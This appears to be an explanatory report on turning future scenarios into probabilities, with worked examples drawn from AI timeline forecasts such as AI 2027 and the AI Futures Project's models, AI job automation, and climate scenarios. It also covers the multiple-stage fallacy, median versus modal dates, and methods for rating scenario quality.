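In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, the remaining two stages would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

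Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used this forecast to illustrate what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them into a number that is much too small. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how different the race would look once Trump had won the early stages. Other people forget that an outcome can be reached in several ways, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. And because people rarely give any stage a probability as high as 98%, a sceptic can make any outcome look very unlikely by adding stages.

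Treating events as independent can cause a very large error when they share a cause. Suppose a story about office work has five events: companies cut trainee posts, universities lose applicants, rents fall in business districts, a new party campaigns against AI, and parliament passes a basic income. A reader gives each a 50% chance. If the events were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

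But suppose all five depend on whether AI replaces office workers quickly, which also has a 50% chance. If it does, each event has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Every event taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 29.5%

The first event has a 50% chance. Once it has happened, fast replacement looks much more likely, so the conditional probability of the second is 82%, the third 89%, and the fourth and fifth about 90% each. Multiplying these figures gives about 30%, more than nine times the roughly 3% a reader would get by multiplying five figures of 50%. The second calculation leaves out what one would learn from the early events about the later ones.

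One event can also make another less likely. Suppose mass dismissals in 2029 have a 60% chance, and unrestricted use of AI in 2030 also has a 60% chance if the dismissals don't affect it. The chance of both is then 36%. If the dismissals would anger voters enough to cut the chance of unrestricted use to 30%, the chance of both is only 18%. Social scenarios often include such backlashes, so it isn't safe to assume that correlation always makes a story more likely.

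The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how hard it can be to say whether someone has committed the fallacy. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the book's case into five stages. Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, sets them out in a reply:

| What could prevent disaster | Its probability | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
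| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead to a worldwide ban | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that each probability assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms replied that stating this assumption doesn't make the numbers right. For example, if ordinary training and better methods have both failed, safety must be a harder problem than the blogger expected, and that should affect the remaining estimates. The list also left out routes to disaster such as people misusing an obedient AI, to which the blogger separately gave 8%. Even a modest reduction in the chances of the three middle safeguards, from 70%, 70% and 60% to 50%, 50% and 40%, would roughly quadruple the total risk, to 10.8%.

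Harms also showed that the same method can make disaster look likely, even when each yearly estimate sounds cautious. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year of the next century, given that it has survived so far, ends up with a 63% chance of extinction (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That 63% has no basis if the person chose 99% for a year like 2093 without knowing anything about that year.

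Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, so the fallacy lies in how people choose the numbers. Yudkowsky also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman for using the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in Tetlock's tournaments remembered the best forecasters using the method all the time. Accusing someone of the multiple-stage fallacy is therefore useful only if the accuser names the probability that is too low or the route that is missing.

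### Plausible but unlikely

Many scenario planners avoid probabilities and ask only whether a scenario is *plausible*. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) tries to define this more clearly. It calls a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence that it could happen (that it is "occurrable"). Its example is the fall of Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt in 2011. This was improbable beforehand, but a planner could have defended it as plausible because similar governments had fallen in comparable circumstances.

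Under this definition, plausibility differs from probability, consistency and desirability. A plausible scenario may be improbable, though any highly probable scenario is plausible. A plausible scenario must be consistent, but consistency alone isn't enough. Whether people want a scenario to happen doesn't determine whether it could.

Keeler, whose thesis includes the article, sets out six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest. The examples here are for a scenario about Ohio's schools:

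| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Theory or early signs suggest that it could happen | AI tutors replace every teacher |
| 2. It happened in the past, in different conditions | Most children learn at home, as in the COVID-19 closures |
| 3. It happens elsewhere, in different conditions | Most pupils have paid tutoring after school, as in South Korea |
| 4. It happens elsewhere, in similar conditions | A big district bans AI for younger pupils, as New York did |
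| 5. It happened in the same place, in similar conditions | Voters turn down a tax increase for schools |
| 6. It is happening in the same place now | Students use chatbots for homework |

The assessor grades each element of a scenario separately. If any element doesn't reach the first level, the whole scenario counts as implausible. Otherwise, it counts as highly plausible if most of its elements reach the sixth level.

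Wiek and colleagues tried this on *Phoenix Overwhelmed*, a scenario in which life in the Arizona city is much worse by 2050. Heat trapped by the city makes days and nights in the built-up area 3 to 5 degrees Fahrenheit hotter. This reaches level six because it continues a trend seen since the 1970s. The city government also makes sustainability a high priority, which reaches level four because Denver and Austin had done so but Phoenix had not. The researchers judged the scenario highly plausible because every element reached at least level four and half reached level six. Two of them had worked on the scenarios they were grading, and an outsider might have been stricter about whether Denver is similar enough to Phoenix.

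*Phoenix Overwhelmed* has 18 elements. If each had an 80% chance given those before it, the chance of all 18 would be under 2%. A scenario can therefore get nearly the best grade for plausibility and still be very unlikely. The grades are also biased towards whatever is already happening. In 2023, after more than a decade of growth in call-centre employment, continued growth would have reached level six, just before employment began to decline.

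Some researchers doubt that plausibility is separate from probability. Keeler quotes Morgan and Keith, who wrote in 2008 that they could find no sensible meaning for words like "plausible" except as "synonyms for relative subjective probability". Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question whether planners have to choose between the two. Morgan and Keith are right that calling one scenario plausible and another implausible implies that the first is more likely. But the six kinds of evidence add information, because "15%" alone doesn't show whether the estimate comes from a trend in the same city or from a theory that nobody has tried.

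Another difficulty, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes in *(Im)Plausibility2*, is that readers of a scenario have to judge what would be plausible in a world that is itself only more or less plausible. In *AI 2027*, companies almost stop hiring programmers in July 2027, after a cheap AI that outperforms most programmers goes on sale. This seems close to inevitable if readers accept that the product exists, but they can't assume it will exist when they estimate how likely the drop in hiring is in reality.

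The two parts of this claim get different grades on the six levels. American companies are already hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, so a fall in the hiring of junior programmers reaches level six. The evidence for a near halt across the country is much weaker. Individual software companies have frozen hiring in bad years, but under different conditions and on a smaller scale, so level two is a fair grade. The claim is plausible, but a reader still has to estimate separately how likely it is.

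### Putting a number on one claim

The hiring claim from *AI 2027* is good to practise on because it is about society and people will be able to check it. The probabilities below are illustrative.

1. **Strip the detail.** The month, the fictional company and its product don't matter to a student choosing a degree. "Almost stop" needs a definition. The broad claim becomes "in 2028, American employers will hire at least three quarters fewer junior programmers than in 2022".

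2. **List the essential claims.** Three are enough. AI can cheaply do nearly all the work that employers used to give junior programmers. Employers respond by doing without juniors, instead of having them supervise AI and produce more software. The fall reaches three quarters by 2028. Regulators aren't on the list, because employers seldom need permission to let AI write software, whereas an insurer may need it to let AI settle claims.

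3. **Estimate each claim given the earlier ones.** A reader might give the ability 90%, the decision to do without juniors 60%, and the speed of the fall 40%. For the last figure, the reader should picture a world in which employers have already chosen to do without juniors. In that world, rivals' savings would put pressure on any company that kept recruiting. The product is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%.

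4. **Check against base rates.** A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar things have happened. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year in early 2026. Suppose that a quarter of this age group normally turns 26 each year and that new recruits replace them. If recruitment fell by three quarters, employment in the group would drop by about 19% in the first year (25% leave and 6% arrive). That is five times as fast as the recorded fall. Programmers may be doing worse than the average for exposed occupations, and AI has improved since then, but 40% now looks high. With 25% instead, the product is 13.5%. The reader could also look up how quickly travel agencies stopped recruiting once people could book online.

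5. **Ask what else could produce the same outcome.** A deep recession could stop recruitment, and so could a large move of programming work to cheaper countries. If these routes together have a 5% chance and are independent of the AI route, the chance that at least one of them leads to the outcome is 1 − (0.865 × 0.95), or about 18%.

The right figure to use depends on the decision. A minister considering a tax on AI needs the 13.5%, because the tax would do nothing about a recession. The 18% is the figure for a college deciding how many programming students to admit, since its graduates would be out of work whether AI or a recession was the cause.

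## Relating a story to a distribution

An 18% chance that junior hiring collapses by 2028 is one point on a distribution, which would also give the chances of a collapse by 2030 and by 2040. A storyline has to place the collapse in a particular month, and readers tend to take that month as the forecast. This can mislead them about when the collapse will probably happen, how eventful the years before it will be, and how quickly one change will follow another.

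### The modal year and the median

In January 2026 the press covered the difference between the modal year used in *AI 2027* and its authors' later medians. The team had just published a new model, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The article gave the early 2030s, instead of 2027, as the date for AI that can write software by itself.

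The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared two different kinds of number. The old date was a modal year, and the new one was the model's result with every uncertain quantity set to its median. The newspapers also attributed the default estimates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when they were Lifland's. The Independent, one of the newspapers the team criticised, did quote Kokotajlo's own explanation: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

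A fair comparison, of old medians with new ones, gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland told AXRP that the modal (most likely) year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, so a journalist working quickly would have had trouble finding the right numbers to compare.

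A writer can prevent this with two sentences at the top of the story. For the invented forecast about junior programmers at the start of this report, they could be: "In this story, the number of junior programming jobs halves in 2028, which we think is the most likely year. We give this a 30% chance of happening by then, a 57% chance by the end of 2030 and a 15% chance of happening after 2040 or never."

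The late dates deserve a mention because they can be very late. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), gave these dates for the automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
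| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median is two and a half years after his 10% date but almost 41 years before his 90% date, so no single year can represent his forecast. A school that read only "2030" might plan for 2028 to 2032, which leaves out much of what Lifland thinks could happen.

### The most likely path and a typical one

A storyline built from the likeliest event in each month leaves out the shocks, and Lifland's example of a 3% monthly chance of a major surprise shows how large this error becomes in a long story. The 14 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2040 have 168 months. The average number of surprises is 168 × 0.03, or about five, and the chance of none is 0.97¹⁶⁸, or 0.6%. Yet the path without surprises is still more likely than any other single path:

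| Surprises | Possible paths | Chance of each path | Chance of this number of surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 167 | 0.6% |
| One | 168 | 1 in 5,400 | 3.1% |
| Five | About 1 billion | 1 in 5.9 billion | 17.8% |

Five surprises in five particular months are about 35 million times less likely than no surprises. But five surprises can fall in a billion different combinations of months, so having five is more likely overall than having none. A *typical path* has close to the expected number of surprises, which here means between three and seven in three quarters of all cases.

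A writer can produce a typical path by drawing a random number from 1 to 100 for each month and adding a surprise whenever the number is 3 or lower. A second draw picks the surprise from a list of events such as a war, a recession, a teachers' strike, a court ruling or a leak of pupils' records. The list should also include events that speed things up, such as a sudden fall in the price of household robots. Making all the draws before writing works best, because a writer who already has a plot will be tempted to draw again.

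The 0.6% chance of no surprises assumes that the monthly chance of one is known to be 3%. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average is still five surprises, but the chance of none rises to about 9%, because a long calm is much more likely at 1% than at 3%. Surprises also cause each other, as when a war brings on a recession. So if a writer produces several storylines, one can reasonably be quiet, and another should have more surprises than seems plausible.

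### Why median dates don't add up

Suppose it will take 2, 4 or 8 years for AI tutors to teach maths as well as a good teacher, and schools will then take a further 1, 2 or 9 years to cut their maths staff by a quarter. All three numbers are equally likely in each case, and the second delay doesn't depend on the first. The medians are 4 years and 2 years, so a writer might put the cuts 6 years from now. The nine equally likely totals are:

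| | Schools take 1 year | Schools take 2 years | Schools take 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutors take 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| **Tutors take 4 years** | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| **Tutors take 8 years** | 9 | 10 | 17 |

In order, the totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 17. The middle one is 9, so the median is 9 years, not 6. The chance that the cuts have come by year 6 is only four in nine. A long delay in either step makes the total long, however quick the other step is. The averages of the two steps do add up to the average total (4⅔ + 4 = 8⅔), but an average is no use for an event that may never happen.

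For example, Lifland told AXRP that his median for the automated coder was about 2032 and his median for AGI was about 2035, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. He thinks getting from the automated coder to AGI will probably be quick but could take very long, and the slow cases push his median date for AGI back.

A writer using these forecasts can't keep both median dates and the median gap between the two events. The median dates are three years apart, more than twice Lifland's median gap of 15 months. If the writer adds the median gap to the first date instead, AGI comes in 2033, about two years before his median date. For a story about social effects, the gap usually matters more. A government with three years can hold an election and pass a law on retraining before AGI arrives, but one with 15 months may not finish consulting on the law. The writer should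 therefore choose the date of the first event, add a realistic gap, and state in a note that the second date is earlier than its median.

### How a model produces a distribution

The AI Futures Project gets its distributions by running a calculation many times with different numbers. A simple version from August 2026 uses only three numbers. The first is the *uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median was 2. The second is how long the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) takes to double, which he put at 5 months. The third is the uplift at which the automated coder has arrived, which he put at 20.

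The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, which is 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. But Kokotajlo wasn't sure of any of the three numbers:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
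| Uplift today is only 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer does this thousands of times, each time drawing all three numbers at random from the ranges the forecaster thinks plausible. If the automated coder arrives by the end of 2027 in 30% of the runs, the model's estimate of the probability is 30%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the full model, which works the same way but has many more parts and three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming. In the second, its "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The third stage covers how fast AI improves itself. In some runs superintelligence follows within months, and in others the acceleration fades until companies have built more computing power.

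The forecasters adjust the model's result. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution at both ends. Only some of the model's numbers are based on data, and the team describes the others as intuitive guesses.

Each run is also a bare storyline, with dates but no people, and its dates depend on one another. In December 2025, AI improved itself at least as explosively as in the older model behind *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs with superhuman programmers by 2027. If AI is easy to improve, it will reach that point sooner and advance faster afterwards. Someone who rewrites a 2035 story for 2028 should therefore usually shorten the gaps between later events too, instead of moving every event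 by seven years. Kokotajlo wasn't sure about this link, because a later start would give AI far more computing power to work with.

### titotal's critique of the earlier models

The models published with *AI 2027* were cruder. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code of the forecast for superhuman programmers and found serious problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, counted as the time they take a skilled person. One part of the forecast extended this trend. It gave a 45% chance that the length would keep doubling at a steady rate, leaving aside any speed-up from AI helping to develop AI, and a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

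Doublings that keep getting shorter have an odd consequence. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third 3.65, and even infinitely many of them take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. After 45 months AI can therefore do tasks of any length, whether it started with tasks of 15 minutes or of a billionth of a second. Everything depends on the 10%:

| Each doubling is shorter by | AI can do tasks of any length after |
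|---|---|
| 15% | 2½ years |
| 10% | 3¾ years |
| 5% | 7½ years |
| 1% | 37½ years |

titotal complained that there was hardly any evidence for this particular curve, and that the simulations used exactly 10% every time.

Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected several mistakes and paid titotal $500. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that nobody can forecast AGI from data alone, and that it is better to publish the least bad model available and let others find its faults than to keep one's reasoning private. Lifland later defended the curve's general shape on AXRP, arguing that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, the trend has to reach infinity at some point. But he called the difficulty of choosing the exact curve one of the method's biggest limitations. He also said that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems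 before titotal did.

Both sides have a point, but the fixed 10% is hard to defend. A simulation only includes the uncertainties its makers put into it. If they fix a number that is a guess, the distribution comes out too narrow, and thousands of runs make it look more reliable than it is. The newer model allows a wide range of values for this number.

Switching to the new model also changed the forecast more than anything that had happened in the world since April. With Lifland's estimates, the date for superhuman programmers moved from January 2027, in the version of the old model where doublings speed up, to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI that helps with research before it can do all the programming. The old model had exaggerated that boost, partly because of a bug. Another year came from counting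 the computing power that experiments need, and about one more from slower expected growth in computing power and staff. Only about one year came from new estimates of numbers such as the speed of METR's trend.

### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

Both authors' medians for AGI moved later during 2025 and then came back:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
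|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his dates in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the old model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for earlier dates. They estimated that METR's trend had a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, down from their previous estimate of 5.5. Anthropic's programming tool was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. And the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at the pace Lifland and Kokotajlo had measured by comparing them with *AI 2027*.

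These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2029 by August 2021, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 by January 2024. A median summarizes what one person believes at the time, and a reader in 2021 who treated Lifland's 2060 as a fact would have been badly prepared for the next five years.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on METR's trend, on uplift and on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the team a little more confident.

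Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate of Anthropic's doubled pace that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by then was less than 4%. The three methods had agreed, but they differed only in how they estimated when the automated coder would arrive. They shared the rest of the model, so they could all be wrong about the speedup at once. The December 2025 correction that made the new model more conservative had also reduced the size of this effect in the model.

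METR's estimate is uncertain. The organisation would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Also, events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25. But a result like this should still lower one's trust in the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought that so large a speed-up had a 30% chance if it wasn't. The chance that the model was sound and the speed-up happened was then 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.6%, and the chance that the model was unsound and the speed-up happened was 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Once the speed-up has happened, the chance that the model is unsound is 3 ÷ (3.6 + 3), or about 45%, up from 10%.

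Even cautious forecasters can put too little probability on early dates, as well as too much. The team had warned for years that AI might move fast, and it was still surprised by the speed.

To make new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the model but threw out every run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that can replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. This filtering applies conditional probability directly, but it relies on a small minority of runs from a model that had just failed a test. The team therefore also extended some simple trends, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

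Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people have changed their minds too quickly. METR's report gives evidence about AI automating AI research, but it doesn't cover the next step, from automated research to AGI. Those who expect AGI much later mostly doubt that step, because an automated researcher may still lack data from other kinds of work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the two questions, seeing strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

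The insurance city loses its claims handlers when AI can deal with flooded basements and angry customers, and faster AI research doesn't guarantee that. So a writer who accepts METR's estimate should bring forward events inside AI companies by more than events in offices and schools.

### A much later median

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. The two dates are about 13 years apart, so they seem to be describing different futures.

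Their probabilities are closer. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case. Erdil mainly doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development without much more computing power and real-world data. If it can't, progress depends on building more data centres and collecting more data, which takes years. Erdil still expected AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

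It is more useful to keep both forecasts and give each a weight than to pick one or settle on a date halfway between their medians, as a reader who knew only the medians might. Settling on the halfway date, around 2033 or 2034, would be a mistake because neither forecaster has singled out those years. Someone who trusts the two equally would give at least a 35% chance to very powerful AI before 2029, and would also take seriously a world in which most people still have jobs in 2040.

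### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Climate scientists have argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them were. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that governments can't decide how much to spend on preventing extreme warming unless they know how likely it is, and that if experts don't estimate this, people who know less will.

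Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* the same year. Natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which affect each other, and on choices people have not yet made. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that probabilities would make opinions look more precise than they are.

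Their argument is strongest for the choices of the people who will read the scenario. Telling a minister that there is a 70% chance the ministry will ban AI tutors isn't useful, because the minister will make that decision. The argument is weaker for everything else. For example, the minister can't control how good the tutors will be in 2032, and so needs an estimate. A writer can respect both arguments by leaving the reader's decisions open and giving conditional probabilities for what would follow: "If the ministry bans AI tutors in primary schools, we think there is a 60% chance that most parents will pay for them at home."

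Later events in climate research mostly support Schneider. One of a later set of four scenarios, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts of extra heat per square metre that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. It was meant as a high case, near the top of the published range for a world without climate policies, but many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Nature* in 2020, pointing out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century.

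Other researchers replied that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, so the scenario was still useful for the next few decades. But a scenario can match events for 15 years and still be unlikely to match the next 80. Similarly, accurate predictions for 2026 in *AI 2027* do little to show that its account of 2029 is right.

The technical papers on RCP8.5 explained that it was a high case, and *AI 2027* gave its authors' medians in a footnote, but most readers saw neither. A story's probability should therefore be in the title or first paragraph, where people who quote the story will find it.

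### A distribution without a story

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, takes the opposite approach. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks several hundred people, including computer scientists, economists and experienced forecasters, for probabilities about AI and its effects, many of them effects on society. In the first results, from late 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours in 2030. The median forecast for the share of adults using AI daily for company or emotional support was about 15% in 2030 and about 30% in 2040.

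These forecasts cover topics that *AI 2027* covers in only a sentence or two, and the institute can check them later. They also show how much the experts disagree, which one team's storyline can't do. But they don't explain how the predicted changes would happen. If AI assists with 18% of working hours, most employees may be using it for an hour or two a day, or a few professions may be using it for almost everything while nurses and builders hardly use it. The first case calls for a short course for everyone, and the second for help aimed at a few towns.

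Putting the median answers side by side also doesn't produce a scenario. The experts who expect the most AI at work may also expect the most AI companions, or they may expect people with more free time to see more of their friends. Separate forecasts don't show which is true, so the panel would have to ask a conditional question, such as "If AI assists with at least 40% of working hours in 2030, what share of adults will use it for company every day?"

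### Giving each storyline a share

A writer can combine stories with a distribution by dividing the distribution into parts, writing one storyline for each part, and labelling each storyline with the probability of its part. Scott Alexander gave *AI 2027* a rough label of this kind when he told readers of Astral Codex Ten to treat it as a fast scenario, but no slower storylines accompanied it.

The insurance city could start with the year in which half its claims handlers will have lost their jobs. Suppose the council's forecasters give this (invented) distribution:

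| Half the jobs gone | Storyline | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By 2032 | Regulators approve AI quickly, and the largest insurer empties its offices in 2031 | 20% |
| 2033 to 2037 | A union agreement delays dismissals, and most of them come in 2035 | 30% |
| 2038 to 2045 | A scandal over wrongly rejected claims stops automation for years, and the jobs go by 2041 | 20% |
| After 2045 or never | The law requires a person to decide every disputed claim | 20% |
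| None of these fits | No storyline | 10% |

Each storyline's main date should be near the middle of its part of the distribution. If the writer chose 2037 for the second storyline, the council would get one story about 2031 and another about 2037, with nothing about the years between. The first storyline should also be fast in other ways, with local shops and the college affected soon after the offices. The writer then draws a separate set of surprises for each storyline.

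The 20% beside the first storyline is the chance that half the jobs are gone by 2032. The chance that the largest insurer empties its offices in 2031 must be smaller. The label should make clear what the 20% covers: "This story stands for the fastest fifth of the futures we consider possible."

The last row allows for surprises like the one in November 2026. The insurers might merge and leave the city for reasons unrelated to AI, or floods might become so frequent that the city needs twice as many claims handlers. Forecasters who leave out such a row are implying that the other rows cover every possible outcome.

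The council can update the shares when something happens, in the same way that the AI Futures Project filtered its runs. Suppose regulators let AI settle claims by the end of 2028. For each part, the forecasters estimate how likely this approval would have been if that part were the true one, and multiply the estimate by the old share. They then divide each product by the total, which is 40%:

| Half the jobs gone | Old share | Chance of approval by 2028 | Product | New share |
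|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2032 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 40% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 2038 to 2045 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| After 2045 or never | 20% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| None of these fits | 10% | 30% | 3% | 7.5% |

This doesn't require rewriting the storylines, although any that assumed a later approval will need a new beginning. The two early parts now make up more than three quarters of the total, so the next storyline the city pays for should cover 2033 or 2034, between the two it already has.

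## Comparing rival scenarios

The insurance city's storylines all came from one distribution, so the council could compare them by their probabilities. Scenarios by different authors end in different years, cover different subjects and seldom state how likely they are. A reader can still compare them in three steps: rate each one's quality, restate them using the same variables and dates, and find the assumptions behind their disagreements.

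### Rating quality before the outcome is known

Nobody choosing between scenarios today can wait until 2035 to see which was right, but anyone can check how carefully the writers worked. Dhami, Wicke and Önkal, in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, used five criteria. Applied to a story about AI in schools, they lead to questions like these:

| Criterion | Question |
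|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the story cover budgets, unions and parents as well as software? |
| Relevance | Is it about the kind of school and the decision the reader cares about? |
| Plausibility | Could each event happen, given what people know now? |
| Coherence | Do the events fit together without contradiction? |
| Transparency | Can a reader follow how one effect leads to the next? |

The researchers trained participants in the "cone of plausibility", a technique from intelligence analysis. The analyst lists the forces at work, makes an assumption about each, writes a baseline story, and then changes some assumptions to get alternatives. The participants had to imagine what might happen within six months if Turkey stopped letting Syrian refugees in. They wrote three scenarios on average: a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were more likely to do well on coherence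 than on any other criterion. The three types were equally good, but the scenarios participants wrote first did better on relevance and transparency than the later ones.

If coherence is the easiest quality to achieve, a coherent story is only weak evidence that its writer was careful. The effect of order matters for sets of scenarios. If a team writes its fast story first and its slow story last, the slow one may look less convincing only because the team was tired. Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, applied the same criteria to scenarios about migration and examined how quality was related to the number of forces writers had considered and the warning signs they had listed.

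In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) drew up criteria for judging crisis scenarios. They added creativity as a criterion because a scenario that contains only familiar events doesn't prepare people for an unfamiliar crisis. Before using the method in their own research, they had scholars and practitioners try it and measured how well the ratings agreed, since ratings are of little use if they depend on who gives them.

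Simple percentages exaggerate such agreement. Suppose an economist and a union official each judge 20 AI scenarios plausible or implausible. Each calls 14 of them plausible, and they agree on 16, or 80%. But if both had handed out their 14 favourable verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

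(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The two raters therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They would learn most by discussing the four scenarios they rated differently.

*The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) evaluated 213 scenarios, nearly all written quickly during the first wave of the pandemic. Two raters who knew scenario planning but not the purpose of the study classified each scenario on 11 points, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Crawford and Wright looked for scenarios that came in sets, were written with help from the people affected, and were revised as events unfolded. They also wanted the scenarios to include powerful groups acting in their own interest and to explain what readers could do.

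Most of the scenarios did poorly on the process used to produce them. Outsiders such as consultants and journalists wrote 77% of them without involving the organisations or communities concerned. Decision-makers took part in only 25 scenarios, from five publications. Only five organisations revisited their scenarios before the first wave ended, and one of them, the consultancy PwC, added new data to its report but reprinted its two scenarios word for word. The content was more mixed, and some of the stories were detailed and imaginative. The 77% may be too high for scenarios in general, because the sample was mostly in English and consultancies may publish more than others to attract customers. AI scenarios probably share the weakness in process, since researchers and policy specialists write most of them and claims handlers and teachers seldom take part.

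Crawford and Wright couldn't find out whether the scenarios had influenced anyone, and ratings of this kind don't measure accuracy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* would score well because it belongs to a varied set, states its assumptions and went through rounds of expert comment, yet AI progress did not flatten by late 2026 as it does in the story. *AI 2027* would lose marks for being a single scenario, but it was much closer to what happened in AI research that year. Ratings can help a reader decide which scenarios are worth reading closely, but they are no reason to consider a scenario more probable.

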